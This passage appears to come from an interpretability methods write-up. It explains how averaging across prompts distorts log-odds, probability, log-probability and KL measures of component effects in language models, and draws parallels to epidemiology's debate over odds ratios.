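| +1 and −1 | −1 | −0.80 | −19.0 points |
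| +2 and −2 | −1 | −0.45 | −11.1 points |
| +3 and −3 | −1 | −0.20 | −5.1 points |
| +4 and −4 | −1 | −0.08 | −2.0 points |

We can derive what determines the shrinkage when the shift is small. Let pᵢ be the baseline probability on prompt i and p̄ the average of these probabilities.

1. A small shift β changes the probability on prompt i by about β pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).
2. The average of pᵢ² is p̄² + Var(p), so the average probability changes by about β [p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)].
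3. Converting a small change in p̄ to log-odds means dividing it by p̄(1 − p̄).
4. The pooled effect is therefore about β × [1 − Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄))].

The fraction in the last step is a share of variance. If a researcher samples one answer to each prompt and marks it right or wrong, the marks have variance p̄(1 − p̄). Var(p) is the part that comes from some prompts being easier than others, and the rest comes from chance within prompts. The fraction of a small effect that remains after pooling equals the within-prompt share of this variance. For baselines of +3 and −3, the formula gives 18%, close to the 20% that remains for a shift of 1.

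A ranking depends on the relative sizes of effects, and the formula shows that a wide spread of baselines shrinks even weak effects by a large factor. Kenah writes that non-collapsibility produces a large discrepancy only if the effect is strong and the groups' risks are far apart, which is true of the absolute discrepancy. Kenah's own data, from women in a British study of thyroid and heart disease, illustrate the relative shrinkage. About 15% of those under 65 at the start died within 20 years, and 86% of the older ones. If smoking had an odds ratio of 1.54 in both age groups, a population with about equal numbers of each would have an overall odds ratio of only 1.23. Pooling would thus remove more than half of this modest effect on the log scale.

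The spread of logit differences across real prompts depends on the dataset. On IOI, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gives the wrong name the higher logit on 0.7% of prompts, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.45 if the logit differences are normally distributed. If the two names were also the only possible tokens, a component that always lowered the logit difference by 1 would have a pooled effect of about −0.83. The shrinkage is moderate because IOI prompts come from a few similar templates. A benchmark that mixes trivial questions with ones the model can't answer would be closer to the bottom rows of the table.

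### What pooling does to a ranking

Pooling, like a change of scale, can reorder components only if at least one of them affects some prompts more than others. Phillippo and colleagues show similarly that when a medical treatment's effect varies between patients, averaging the individual log-odds effects can favour a different treatment than pooling the probabilities, because the first measures the average effect on individuals and the second measures the effect on the population's overall probability.

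On a fixed set of prompts, ranking components by pooled log-odds always gives the same order as ranking them by mean probability, because all components share the same pooled baseline and pooled log-odds increase with average probability. In the earlier example where the order of components A and B depended on the scale, A ranks first by mean log-odds effect, but B ranks first by pooled effect (1.09, against 0.34 for A). A researcher who chose log-odds so that confident prompts would count fully loses that advantage by averaging the probabilities before converting them, even though the chart's axis is still labeled "log-odds".

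The mean per-prompt effect and the pooled effect can even differ in sign if a component helps on some prompts and hurts on others. Suppose an ablation lowers the log-odds of the right answer from 6 to 2 on one prompt and raises them from 0 to 2 on another. The mean per-prompt effect is −1, so the component seems to support the right answer. But the average probability rises from 74.9% to 88.1%, a pooled effect of +0.91 in log-odds, which suggests the opposite.

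### How the other scales pool

The next table compares the two ways of averaging on each scale, for the prompts with baselines of +3 and −3 and an ablation that lowers both by 1. The KL row assumes two possible tokens.

| Scale | Effect on prompt 1 | Effect on prompt 2 | Mean of the two | Pooled effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.20 |
| Probability | −7.2 points | −2.9 points | −5.1 points | −5.1 points |
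| Log-probability | −0.08 | −0.97 | −0.52 | −0.11 |
| KL divergence | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.005 |

Only probability gives the same result both ways, as it always must.

Log-probability behaves like the risk ratio. The ablation multiplies the probability of the right answer by 0.92 on the first prompt and by 0.38 on the second. The pooled ratio is the average of these, weighted by each prompt's share of the total baseline probability, here 95% and 5%. The pooled effect is the logarithm of that average, so it always lies between the smallest and largest per-prompt effects, but it mostly reflects prompts that the model already answers well. The mean of per-prompt log-probabilities, which is what training loss measures, gives both prompts equal weight and here mostly reflects the one the model gets wrong.

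The pooled KL is smaller than the KL on either prompt. It can never exceed the mean KL, for the following reason.

1. Imagine choosing a prompt at random and then sampling a token from the model. The intact and the ablated model each define a distribution over pairs of prompt and token. The KL between these two distributions is the mean per-prompt KL, because both choose prompts in the same way.
2. The same KL can be split in the other order, with the token first. It then equals the KL between the two pooled token distributions, plus the average KL between the distributions over prompts given the token.
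3. The second part can't be negative, so the pooled KL is at most the mean KL.

Pooled KL can be zero even when an ablation changes the model's predictions on every prompt. If an ablation lowers the probability of "Mary" from 70% to 30% on one prompt and raises it from 30% to 70% on another, the KL is 0.34 on each, but the average distribution hasn't changed, so the pooled KL is 0. Computing KL on each prompt before averaging prevents opposite effects from cancelling in this way.

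If there are only two tokens, the logit difference is the same as the log-odds. In a larger vocabulary, the pooled version is the logarithm of the ratio of the right token's average probability to the wrong token's average probability. It shrinks for the same reason as the log-odds, and it also gives little weight to prompts on which both tokens are improbable.

### Where pooling happens unnoticed

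Most patching studies avoid the problem because they average per-prompt logit differences, and the mean of the changes equals the change in the means. Wang and colleagues and Vaidyanathan and colleagues both reported effects of this kind for IOI. The problem arises when researchers average probabilities, accuracies or sampled answers first and then take log-odds.

Accuracy has to be averaged over prompts before it is converted to log-odds, because each answer is either right or wrong and a single prompt has no log-odds of its own. A logistic regression of correctness on whether a component was ablated estimates a pooled effect unless it also accounts for the prompt. If the answer is the model's top choice, the pooled effect can overstate the shift on each prompt as well as understate it. In the two-token model with baselines of +3 and −3, a shift of −1 leaves accuracy at 50%, so the measured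 effect is zero. With baselines of +0.5 and −0.5, the same shift lowers accuracy from 50% to 0%, which is an infinite change in log-odds.

Pooling sampled answers across prompts gives about the same effect as pooling probabilities. Suppose half of 1,000 prompts have baseline log-odds of +3 and the other half −3, and a researcher samples one answer to each. The intact model gets about 500 right and the ablated model about 449, which again corresponds to an effect of −0.20. Pooling more samples makes this figure more precise but doesn't move it toward the per-prompt effect of −1. Computing log-odds separately for each prompt would recover the −1, but it takes many samples. At log-odds of +3, ten sampled answers are all correct about 60% of the time, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite. Reading the probability directly from the model's output avoids the need to sample, as long as the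 answer comes immediately after the prompt.

Often it doesn't, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of an answer to one prompt is then itself an average:

p(answer) = Σ P(t) × p(answer given t),

where the sum runs over every reasoning text t that the model might write. Suppose half of these texts leave the log-odds of the right answer at +3 and the other half at −3. A component that shifts the final answer by 1 after every text changes the log-odds for the prompt by only 0.20. What looks like a per-prompt effect is pooled over reasoning texts. Jansen, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?*, make the same point about patients, noting that an odds ratio calculated within subgroups is still pooled over every risk factor that the subgroups leave out.

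Comparing runs with similar reasoning doesn't safely avoid this problem if the component was ablated while the model was writing. The ablation may have changed which texts the model wrote, and Didelez and Stensrud warn that causal comparisons within groups generally require groups that the treatment can't affect. A sounder method is to let the intact model write the reasoning, keep those texts fixed, and intervene only while the model produces the answer. The researcher can then average the effects over texts on the log-odds scale. This measures the component's effect on the answer given the reasoning, and excludes any effect it has by changing the reasoning.

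### Comparing datasets and models

Pooled effects are most misleading when compared across datasets whose prompts have different spreads of difficulty. In the table of paired baselines, the same component with the same effect on every prompt scores −1.00 on one dataset and −0.20 on another. Average baseline performance is 50% on both, so it doesn't reveal the difference. Different components can also be ranked in the wrong order. A component that lowers the log-odds by 2 on every prompt has a pooled effect of only −0.54 on the dataset with baselines of +3 and −3. It therefore looks about half as important as a component that lowers them by 1 on the uniform dataset.

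Medical researchers meet this problem when they combine trials. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Campbell and Jansen, 2026) gives an example in which a treatment changes the log-odds of lung disease by −0.5 in both smokers, whose untreated risk is 50%, and non-smokers, whose untreated risk is 12%. Separate trials of smokers and non-smokers each give −0.5, but a third trial with equal numbers of both gives −0.425. The average over the three trials is −0.475, which is not the effect in any of the patient groups. Many analyses allow the effect to vary between trials, but this doesn't help, because a difference in the mix of patients then counts as a difference in what the treatment does. With components, the corresponding mistake would be to conclude that a head does more on one task than on another when only the mix of prompts differs.

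Campbell and Jansen suspect that this bias is usually small compared with the sampling error of a typical trial, and suggest looking more closely when baselines differ by more than one or two units of log-odds. The bias is a greater concern in interpretability research. Researchers can run tens of thousands of prompts, which makes sampling error too small to hide the bias, and a language model's log-odds can easily differ by more than two units between an easy prompt and a hard one.

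The spread can also change over time. In *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation*, Gervasoni, De Bus and colleagues (2026) simulated patients whose treatment always added 1 to the log-odds of the outcome. An unmeasured factor, such as frailty, made some patients more likely to have the outcome, and its variance shrank over five time points. The estimated odds ratio rose steadily towards its true within-patient value of 2.72, as if the treatment were becoming more effective. The estimates stayed level when they repeated the simulation with a continuous outcome and measured the effect as a difference in means. They also report odds ratios of 1.68 and 5.7 at two successive visits in intensive care data, though the treatment's effect may really have changed there.

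Checkpoints from one training run can be misread in the same way, but in the opposite direction. If training makes the model more confident in both its right and wrong answers, the prompts' baseline log-odds spread out and a component's pooled log-odds effect shrinks, even if the component still shifts every prompt's log-odds by the same amount. Comparing a small model with a larger, more confident one carries the same risk. So does comparing coefficients from two logistic regressions that predict whether an answer is right, because each coefficient depends on how much the prompts differ in ways the regression leaves out.

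Switching to probability doesn't make comparisons between datasets safe. The change in mean probability equals the mean of the per-prompt changes, but ablating the component in the table of paired baselines still lowers the mean probability by 23.1 points on one dataset and 5.1 on another, because a fixed shift in log-odds changes the probability less on prompts far from 50%. These figures correctly measure how much the ablation changes the answers on each dataset, but they are a poor guide to whether the component is doing the same thing on both. In this example, only the mean of the per-prompt effects on log-odds is the same on both datasets. With real components that mean may vary too, but a difference would then reflect the effects on individual prompts rather than how the researcher averaged them.

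A reader can sometimes recover the effect on individual prompts from pooled figures. Van Amsterdam and Ranganath addressed the same problem in clinical trials, which tend to publish a pooled odds ratio, although a prediction for one patient requires the odds ratio for patients of that kind. They fit a model of individual risks, constrained so that its pooled odds ratio matches the published one. For a component, the reader would need the intact model's probability on each prompt and the average probability after the ablation, and could then solve the formula above for β. With baselines of +3 and −3 and a pooled probability of 44.9%, the solution is −1. The method assumes that the component shifts every prompt equally, which the reader can't check from the pooled figures.

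## Which purpose calls for which scale

Epidemiologists usually choose a scale based on the decision the number will inform. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a scarce drug that raises the chance of a cure from 4% to 9% in people with a certain gene variant, and from 2% to 5% in everyone else. Giving 100 doses to carriers would produce five additional cures, while giving them to the others would produce three. But the risk ratio (2.25 vs. 2.5) and the odds ratio (2.37 vs. 2.58) are both lower for carriers, so a clinic that relied on either ratio would treat the wrong group.

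### Epidemiology's rules for choosing

The additive scale suits decisions about whom to treat because multiplying a difference in risk by the number of people treated gives the number of cases prevented. In the lung cancer data, removing asbestos lowers the risk by 3.55 percentage points for smokers and 0.56 for non-smokers, so clearing smokers' homes first would save more lives. Ranking by risk ratio, which is 4.7 for smokers and 6.1 for non-smokers, would reverse the order.

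A constant ratio can also be falsely reassuring. VanderWeele and Knol describe a mutation, factor V Leiden, whose carriers have about seven times the usual risk of a blood clot in a vein. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk by about the same factor with or without the mutation, but because carriers start from a higher risk, the contraceptives cause about seven times as many extra clots in them as in the same number of non-carriers. A doctor who looked only at the ratio might conclude that the mutation doesn't matter when prescribing contraceptives.

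One argument for ratios is that they vary less from study to study. Across 125 meta-analyses (each combining several trials of one treatment), tests detected differences between the trials' results in 47% when the results were measured as risk differences and in 35% when they were measured as odds ratios. VanderWeele and Knol caution that the tests may have less power to detect differences on the ratio scale.

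A causal model that implies a ratio is a better reason to use one. Colnet and colleagues prove that each of the usual measures separates a treatment's effect on each group from that group's baseline risk under some model of how the treatment works. One of their examples is Russian roulette, which kills one in six of the players who would otherwise have survived the study period.

| Risk of death without the game | With the game | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Survival ratio |
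|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.50 | 3.00 | 0.83 |
| 70% | 75% | 5 points | 1.07 | 1.29 | 0.83 |

Only the survival ratio, which divides one chance of surviving by the other, is the same in both rows. In 1958, Sheps proposed a general rule of dividing by the number of people whom the treatment could have affected. For a harmful treatment, these are the people who would otherwise have escaped the outcome, and for a beneficial one, those who would otherwise have suffered it.

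One beneficial treatment, a drug for high blood pressure, multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 both in patients with a baseline risk of 1.5% and in patients with a baseline risk of 20%. Doctors would have to treat 167 patients in the first group to prevent one stroke, but 13 in the second, so they need the absolute figures as well as the ratio.

The same reasoning applies to language models. A filter that blocks 40% of harmful answers, whatever the prompt, has a constant risk ratio of 0.6. A component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a harmful token has a constant odds ratio. The mechanism determines which measure stays constant, so a researcher who doesn't yet know the mechanism can't assume that any measure will.

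VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting interaction on both scales in almost every study, as they did in a 2012 paper. They cite the STROBE guidelines for observational research in support. A 2009 review found that, of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals, 61% examined interaction but only one reported an additive measure.

### The dispute over odds ratios

A doctor could apply an effect measured in a trial to patients with a different baseline risk if the effect stayed the same across baselines. Epidemiologists call such an effect portable, and they disagree about whether odds ratios are portable.

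In *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020) proposed replacing the risk ratio with the odds ratio. Their best argument is that the risk ratio is limited because probabilities can't exceed 1. If half of the untreated patients have the outcome, the risk ratio can't exceed 2, and at a baseline of 80% the limit is 1.25. A risk ratio of 3 measured in low-risk patients therefore can't hold for high-risk patients, whereas an odds ratio of 3 can hold at any baseline.

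They illustrate this with hypothetical data in which 77% of people with lung cancer and 58% of people without it smoke heavily. The odds ratio is 2.42 however common the cancer is. The risk ratio falls from 2.24 if 10% of the population has cancer to 1.11 if 90% does. Doi and colleagues also examined 140,620 trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews and found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was. They recommend carrying the odds ratio (OR) over to new patients and then converting it into an absolute risk:

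risk with treatment = OR × r / (1 + (OR − 1) × r),

where r is the new patients' risk without treatment.

The best reply is that an odds ratio can stay constant as the baseline changes, but doesn't have to. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Is OR “portable” in meta-analysis?*, object that the 140,620 trials tested many different treatments, and that mixing them could hide a dependence on the baseline within each treatment. They examined 40,243 meta-analyses separately. In most of them, trials with a lower baseline risk had higher odds ratios, and in nearly half, the rank correlation between baseline risk and odds ratio was above 0.5 or below −0.5. In their detailed example, a headache drug, the odds ratio, risk ratio and risk difference all varied with the baseline.

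The "nearly half" figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of these meta-analyses contained only three trials, and with three to five trials a rank correlation that strong arises by chance 33% to 42% of the time. Most of the correlations were negative, which chance can't explain but the method of measurement might. If the untreated patients in a trial do unusually well by chance, its measured baseline will be low and its measured odds ratio high, even if the true odds ratio is the same in every trial.

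Xu, Chivese and colleagues (2022) defend the original proposal. They grant that people misread odds ratios as risk ratios, but consider this trivial compared with the risk ratio's lack of portability. Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, call the case for the odds ratio circular because it assumes a model with a constant odds ratio and then shows that it is constant in that model. They compared both ratios in 20,198 meta-analyses and found that portability varied with the setting, so neither is portable everywhere.

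The charge of circularity is convincing. Because probabilities can't exceed 1, a large risk ratio can't hold across a wide range of baselines, but that doesn't show the odds ratio does. Jansen and colleagues similarly note that an odds ratio always produces a valid probability but can still fail to transfer if the new patients differ in unmeasured risk factors. In their view, the baseline and the effect must both describe the population in question.

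### The same hope behind the logit difference

The case for the logit difference depends on a similar hope. In the example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a component adds 1 to the logit difference whatever the baseline. If real components behave like this, a researcher can measure them on one set of prompts and expect the same effects and ranking on another.

Interpretability researchers have better grounds for this hope than epidemiologists do, because the logits have an additive structure. But this additivity only applies after a component has written its output, so it doesn't guarantee that the component writes the same amount on every prompt. A name mover writes more when it attends more strongly to the name, and an entropy neuron changes the logit difference in proportion to how large that difference already is. It would be as circular as the argument about odds ratios to assume that components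 add fixed amounts and then prefer the logit difference because it gives them constant effects.

A researcher can test the assumption with a scatter plot for each component. Each point is one prompt, with the clean logit difference on the horizontal axis and the change after ablation on the vertical axis. The next table shows three artificial components on prompts with clean logit differences of 1, 3 and 5.

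| How the effect depends on the baseline | Clean 1 | Clean 3 | Clean 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Grows | −0.4 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Shrinks | −2.0 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −1.2 |

The components tie on these prompts. On a dataset of harder prompts like the first one, the third component would rank first and the second last, and the order would reverse on a dataset of easier prompts like the last one. Only the effect of the component in the first row carries over to other datasets.

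The shape of the plot also gives clues to the mechanism. A horizontal band means the component adds a fixed amount. A sloping line through the origin suggests it rescales all the logits. A line with a slope of −1 means ablation leaves the same logit difference on every prompt, so it has probably destroyed the information the model needed. Two separate clouds may come from two prompt templates that use different circuits.

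If the effect depends on the baseline, researchers can report it at several baselines alongside the overall figure, as Xiao and colleagues suggest. For a component, they could report the mean effect on prompts with low, medium and high clean logit differences.

The plot of effect against baseline is more trustworthy for language models than for clinical trials, because the researcher can read both outputs exactly. If the researcher instead estimates probabilities from sampled answers, chance errors in the baseline distort the plot, as lucky control groups do in trials. The researcher can avoid this by using one batch of samples for the baseline on the horizontal axis and a separate batch to calculate the effect.

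A slope doesn't prove that the baseline itself matters, since hard prompts may also differ from easy ones in wording or topic. A stricter test changes the baseline on a fixed prompt, for example by patching another component first, and measures the effect again. A flat plot only covers the baselines in the data. If all the prompts have logit differences between 2 and 5, the plot is no evidence about prompts at −4.

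### Matching the scale to the purpose

The logit difference is the best default for tracing how a model computes an answer, because it comes closest to measuring what each component writes. Its main drawback is that it misses components that affect the correct and wrong answers equally. If no single wrong answer is the natural comparison, log-odds are the alternative. Sometimes no output scale is suitable. For example, to find out what controls a particular name mover head, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest measuring that head's attention to the indirect object, since the final output also reflects everything that happens after the head.

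Probability is the right scale for estimating how many outputs an intervention would change. Adding up the changes in an answer's probability over a set of prompts gives the expected change in how many times the model produces that answer.

The count is correct only if it uses the probabilities the model samples from. Many applications divide the logits by a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens more likely. In the two-token model, reducing the logit difference from 1 to 0 lowers the probability by 23 percentage points at a temperature of 1 and by 38 points at 0.5. If the application always outputs the most probable token, the researcher should count changes in that token instead. Probability also gives a net count, so an intervention that fixes 50 answers and breaks 50 others scores zero.

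Log-probability is the obvious choice for measuring effects on training loss. The prompts must resemble the training text, since a component's effect on 500 sentences about John and Mary may be only weakly related to its effect on the overall loss. The scale also gives a lot of weight to answers that the model almost never produces. A fall in probability from 90% to 9% lowers the log-probability by 2.3 nats, and so does a fall from 0.01% to 0.001%, which hardly anyone using the model would notice.

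KL divergence is suited to detecting any change in behaviour, for instance when checking that removing a component has no side effects. But it is a poor way to detect changes in rare behaviour. Suppose an intervention makes a dangerous token 100 times as likely, raising it from 0.01% to 1%, and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. The KL divergence from the original output is 0.0095, about the same as for moving a harmless token from 50% to 57%. For a particular rare output, it is better to measure the log-odds directly.

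### A rare harmful answer and a common one

These recommendations can conflict when the stakes are high. Suppose a developer wants a model to give fewer harmful answers and can remove only one of two components, X or Y, because each removal also reduces some useful ability. X matters on prompts where the probability of a harmful answer is 0.001, and removing it lowers the log-odds of that answer by 1. Y matters on prompts where the probability is 0.5, and removing it lowers the log-odds by 0.5.

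| Scale | Removing X | Removing Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −1 | −0.5 | X |
| Log-probability | −1.00 | −0.28 | X |
| Probability | −0.06 points | −12.2 points | Y |
| KL divergence | 0.0004 | 0.031 | Y |

(The KL row treats the harmful answer and everything else as two tokens.)

Over 10,000 prompts of each kind, removing X prevents about 6 harmful answers and removing Y prevents about 1,225. To reduce the number of harmful answers in current use, the developer should remove Y, unless the prompts on which X matters are more than about 190 times as common as those on which Y matters.

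There are still good reasons to prefer X. Counting harmful answers gives them all equal weight. If Y's prompts lead to insults and X's lead to instructions for a weapon, preventing 6 answers with weapon instructions may matter more than preventing 1,225 with insults.

Repeated attempts also make a rare failure likely to occur at least once. If the harmful answer to a prompt has a probability of 0.001, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. Removing X lowers this to 31%. On Y's prompts, an attacker has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and removing Y only lowers this to 99.1%. X is therefore a much better component to remove against a persistent attacker, even though the model and the prompts are unchanged.

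The baseline may also rise after release, because users write prompts that the developer didn't test, and some users try to get around the model's safeguards. If removing X still lowers the log-odds by 1, it prevents more harmful answers as the baseline rises towards 50%.

| Baseline probability on X's prompts | Harmful answers prevented per prompt by removing X |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 |
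| 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 |

Removing X overtakes removing Y, at 0.12 per prompt, once the baseline on X's prompts passes about 21%.

This last argument assumes that X's shift of 1 stays the same when the baseline changes. It might not, because a prompt that gets around the safeguards may raise the baseline by stopping X from acting or by bringing in components that X doesn't influence. The developer can check by collecting prompts that make the harmful answer more likely and plotting X's effect against the baseline. The argument from repeated attempts doesn't need this assumption, because it uses the effect at the baseline where the developer measured it.

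### What to report with a ranking

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend storing patching results in a table with a row for each experiment and a column for each scale. With the outputs for each prompt in such a table, a researcher can easily provide five pieces of information that readers need to interpret a ranking:

- The scale, including which tokens count as right and wrong and what any normalised score divides by. Nguyen makes a similar demand of attribution methods, that users name the score they are explaining.
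- The spread of the baseline and not just its average, for example the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the clean log-odds.
- Whether the ranking uses signed or absolute effects and, if absolute, whether the researcher took absolute values before or after averaging over prompts.
- The order of averaging: whether the figures are means of per-prompt effects or pooled effects and, for a normalised score, whether they are means of ratios or ratios of means.
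- How far the ranking agrees with rankings on other scales, which components change places, and which pairs pass the test of sorted outputs.

Most of this fits in a caption, such as this one for a ranking of heads on IOI, with invented results: "Mean per-prompt change in logit difference (indirect object minus subject) when noising each head, over 1,000 prompts. The clean logit difference is 1.7, 3.6 and 5.4 at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Heads are ordered by the absolute value of the mean. The top ten are in the same order in log-probability, but the fourth and seventh swap places in probability."
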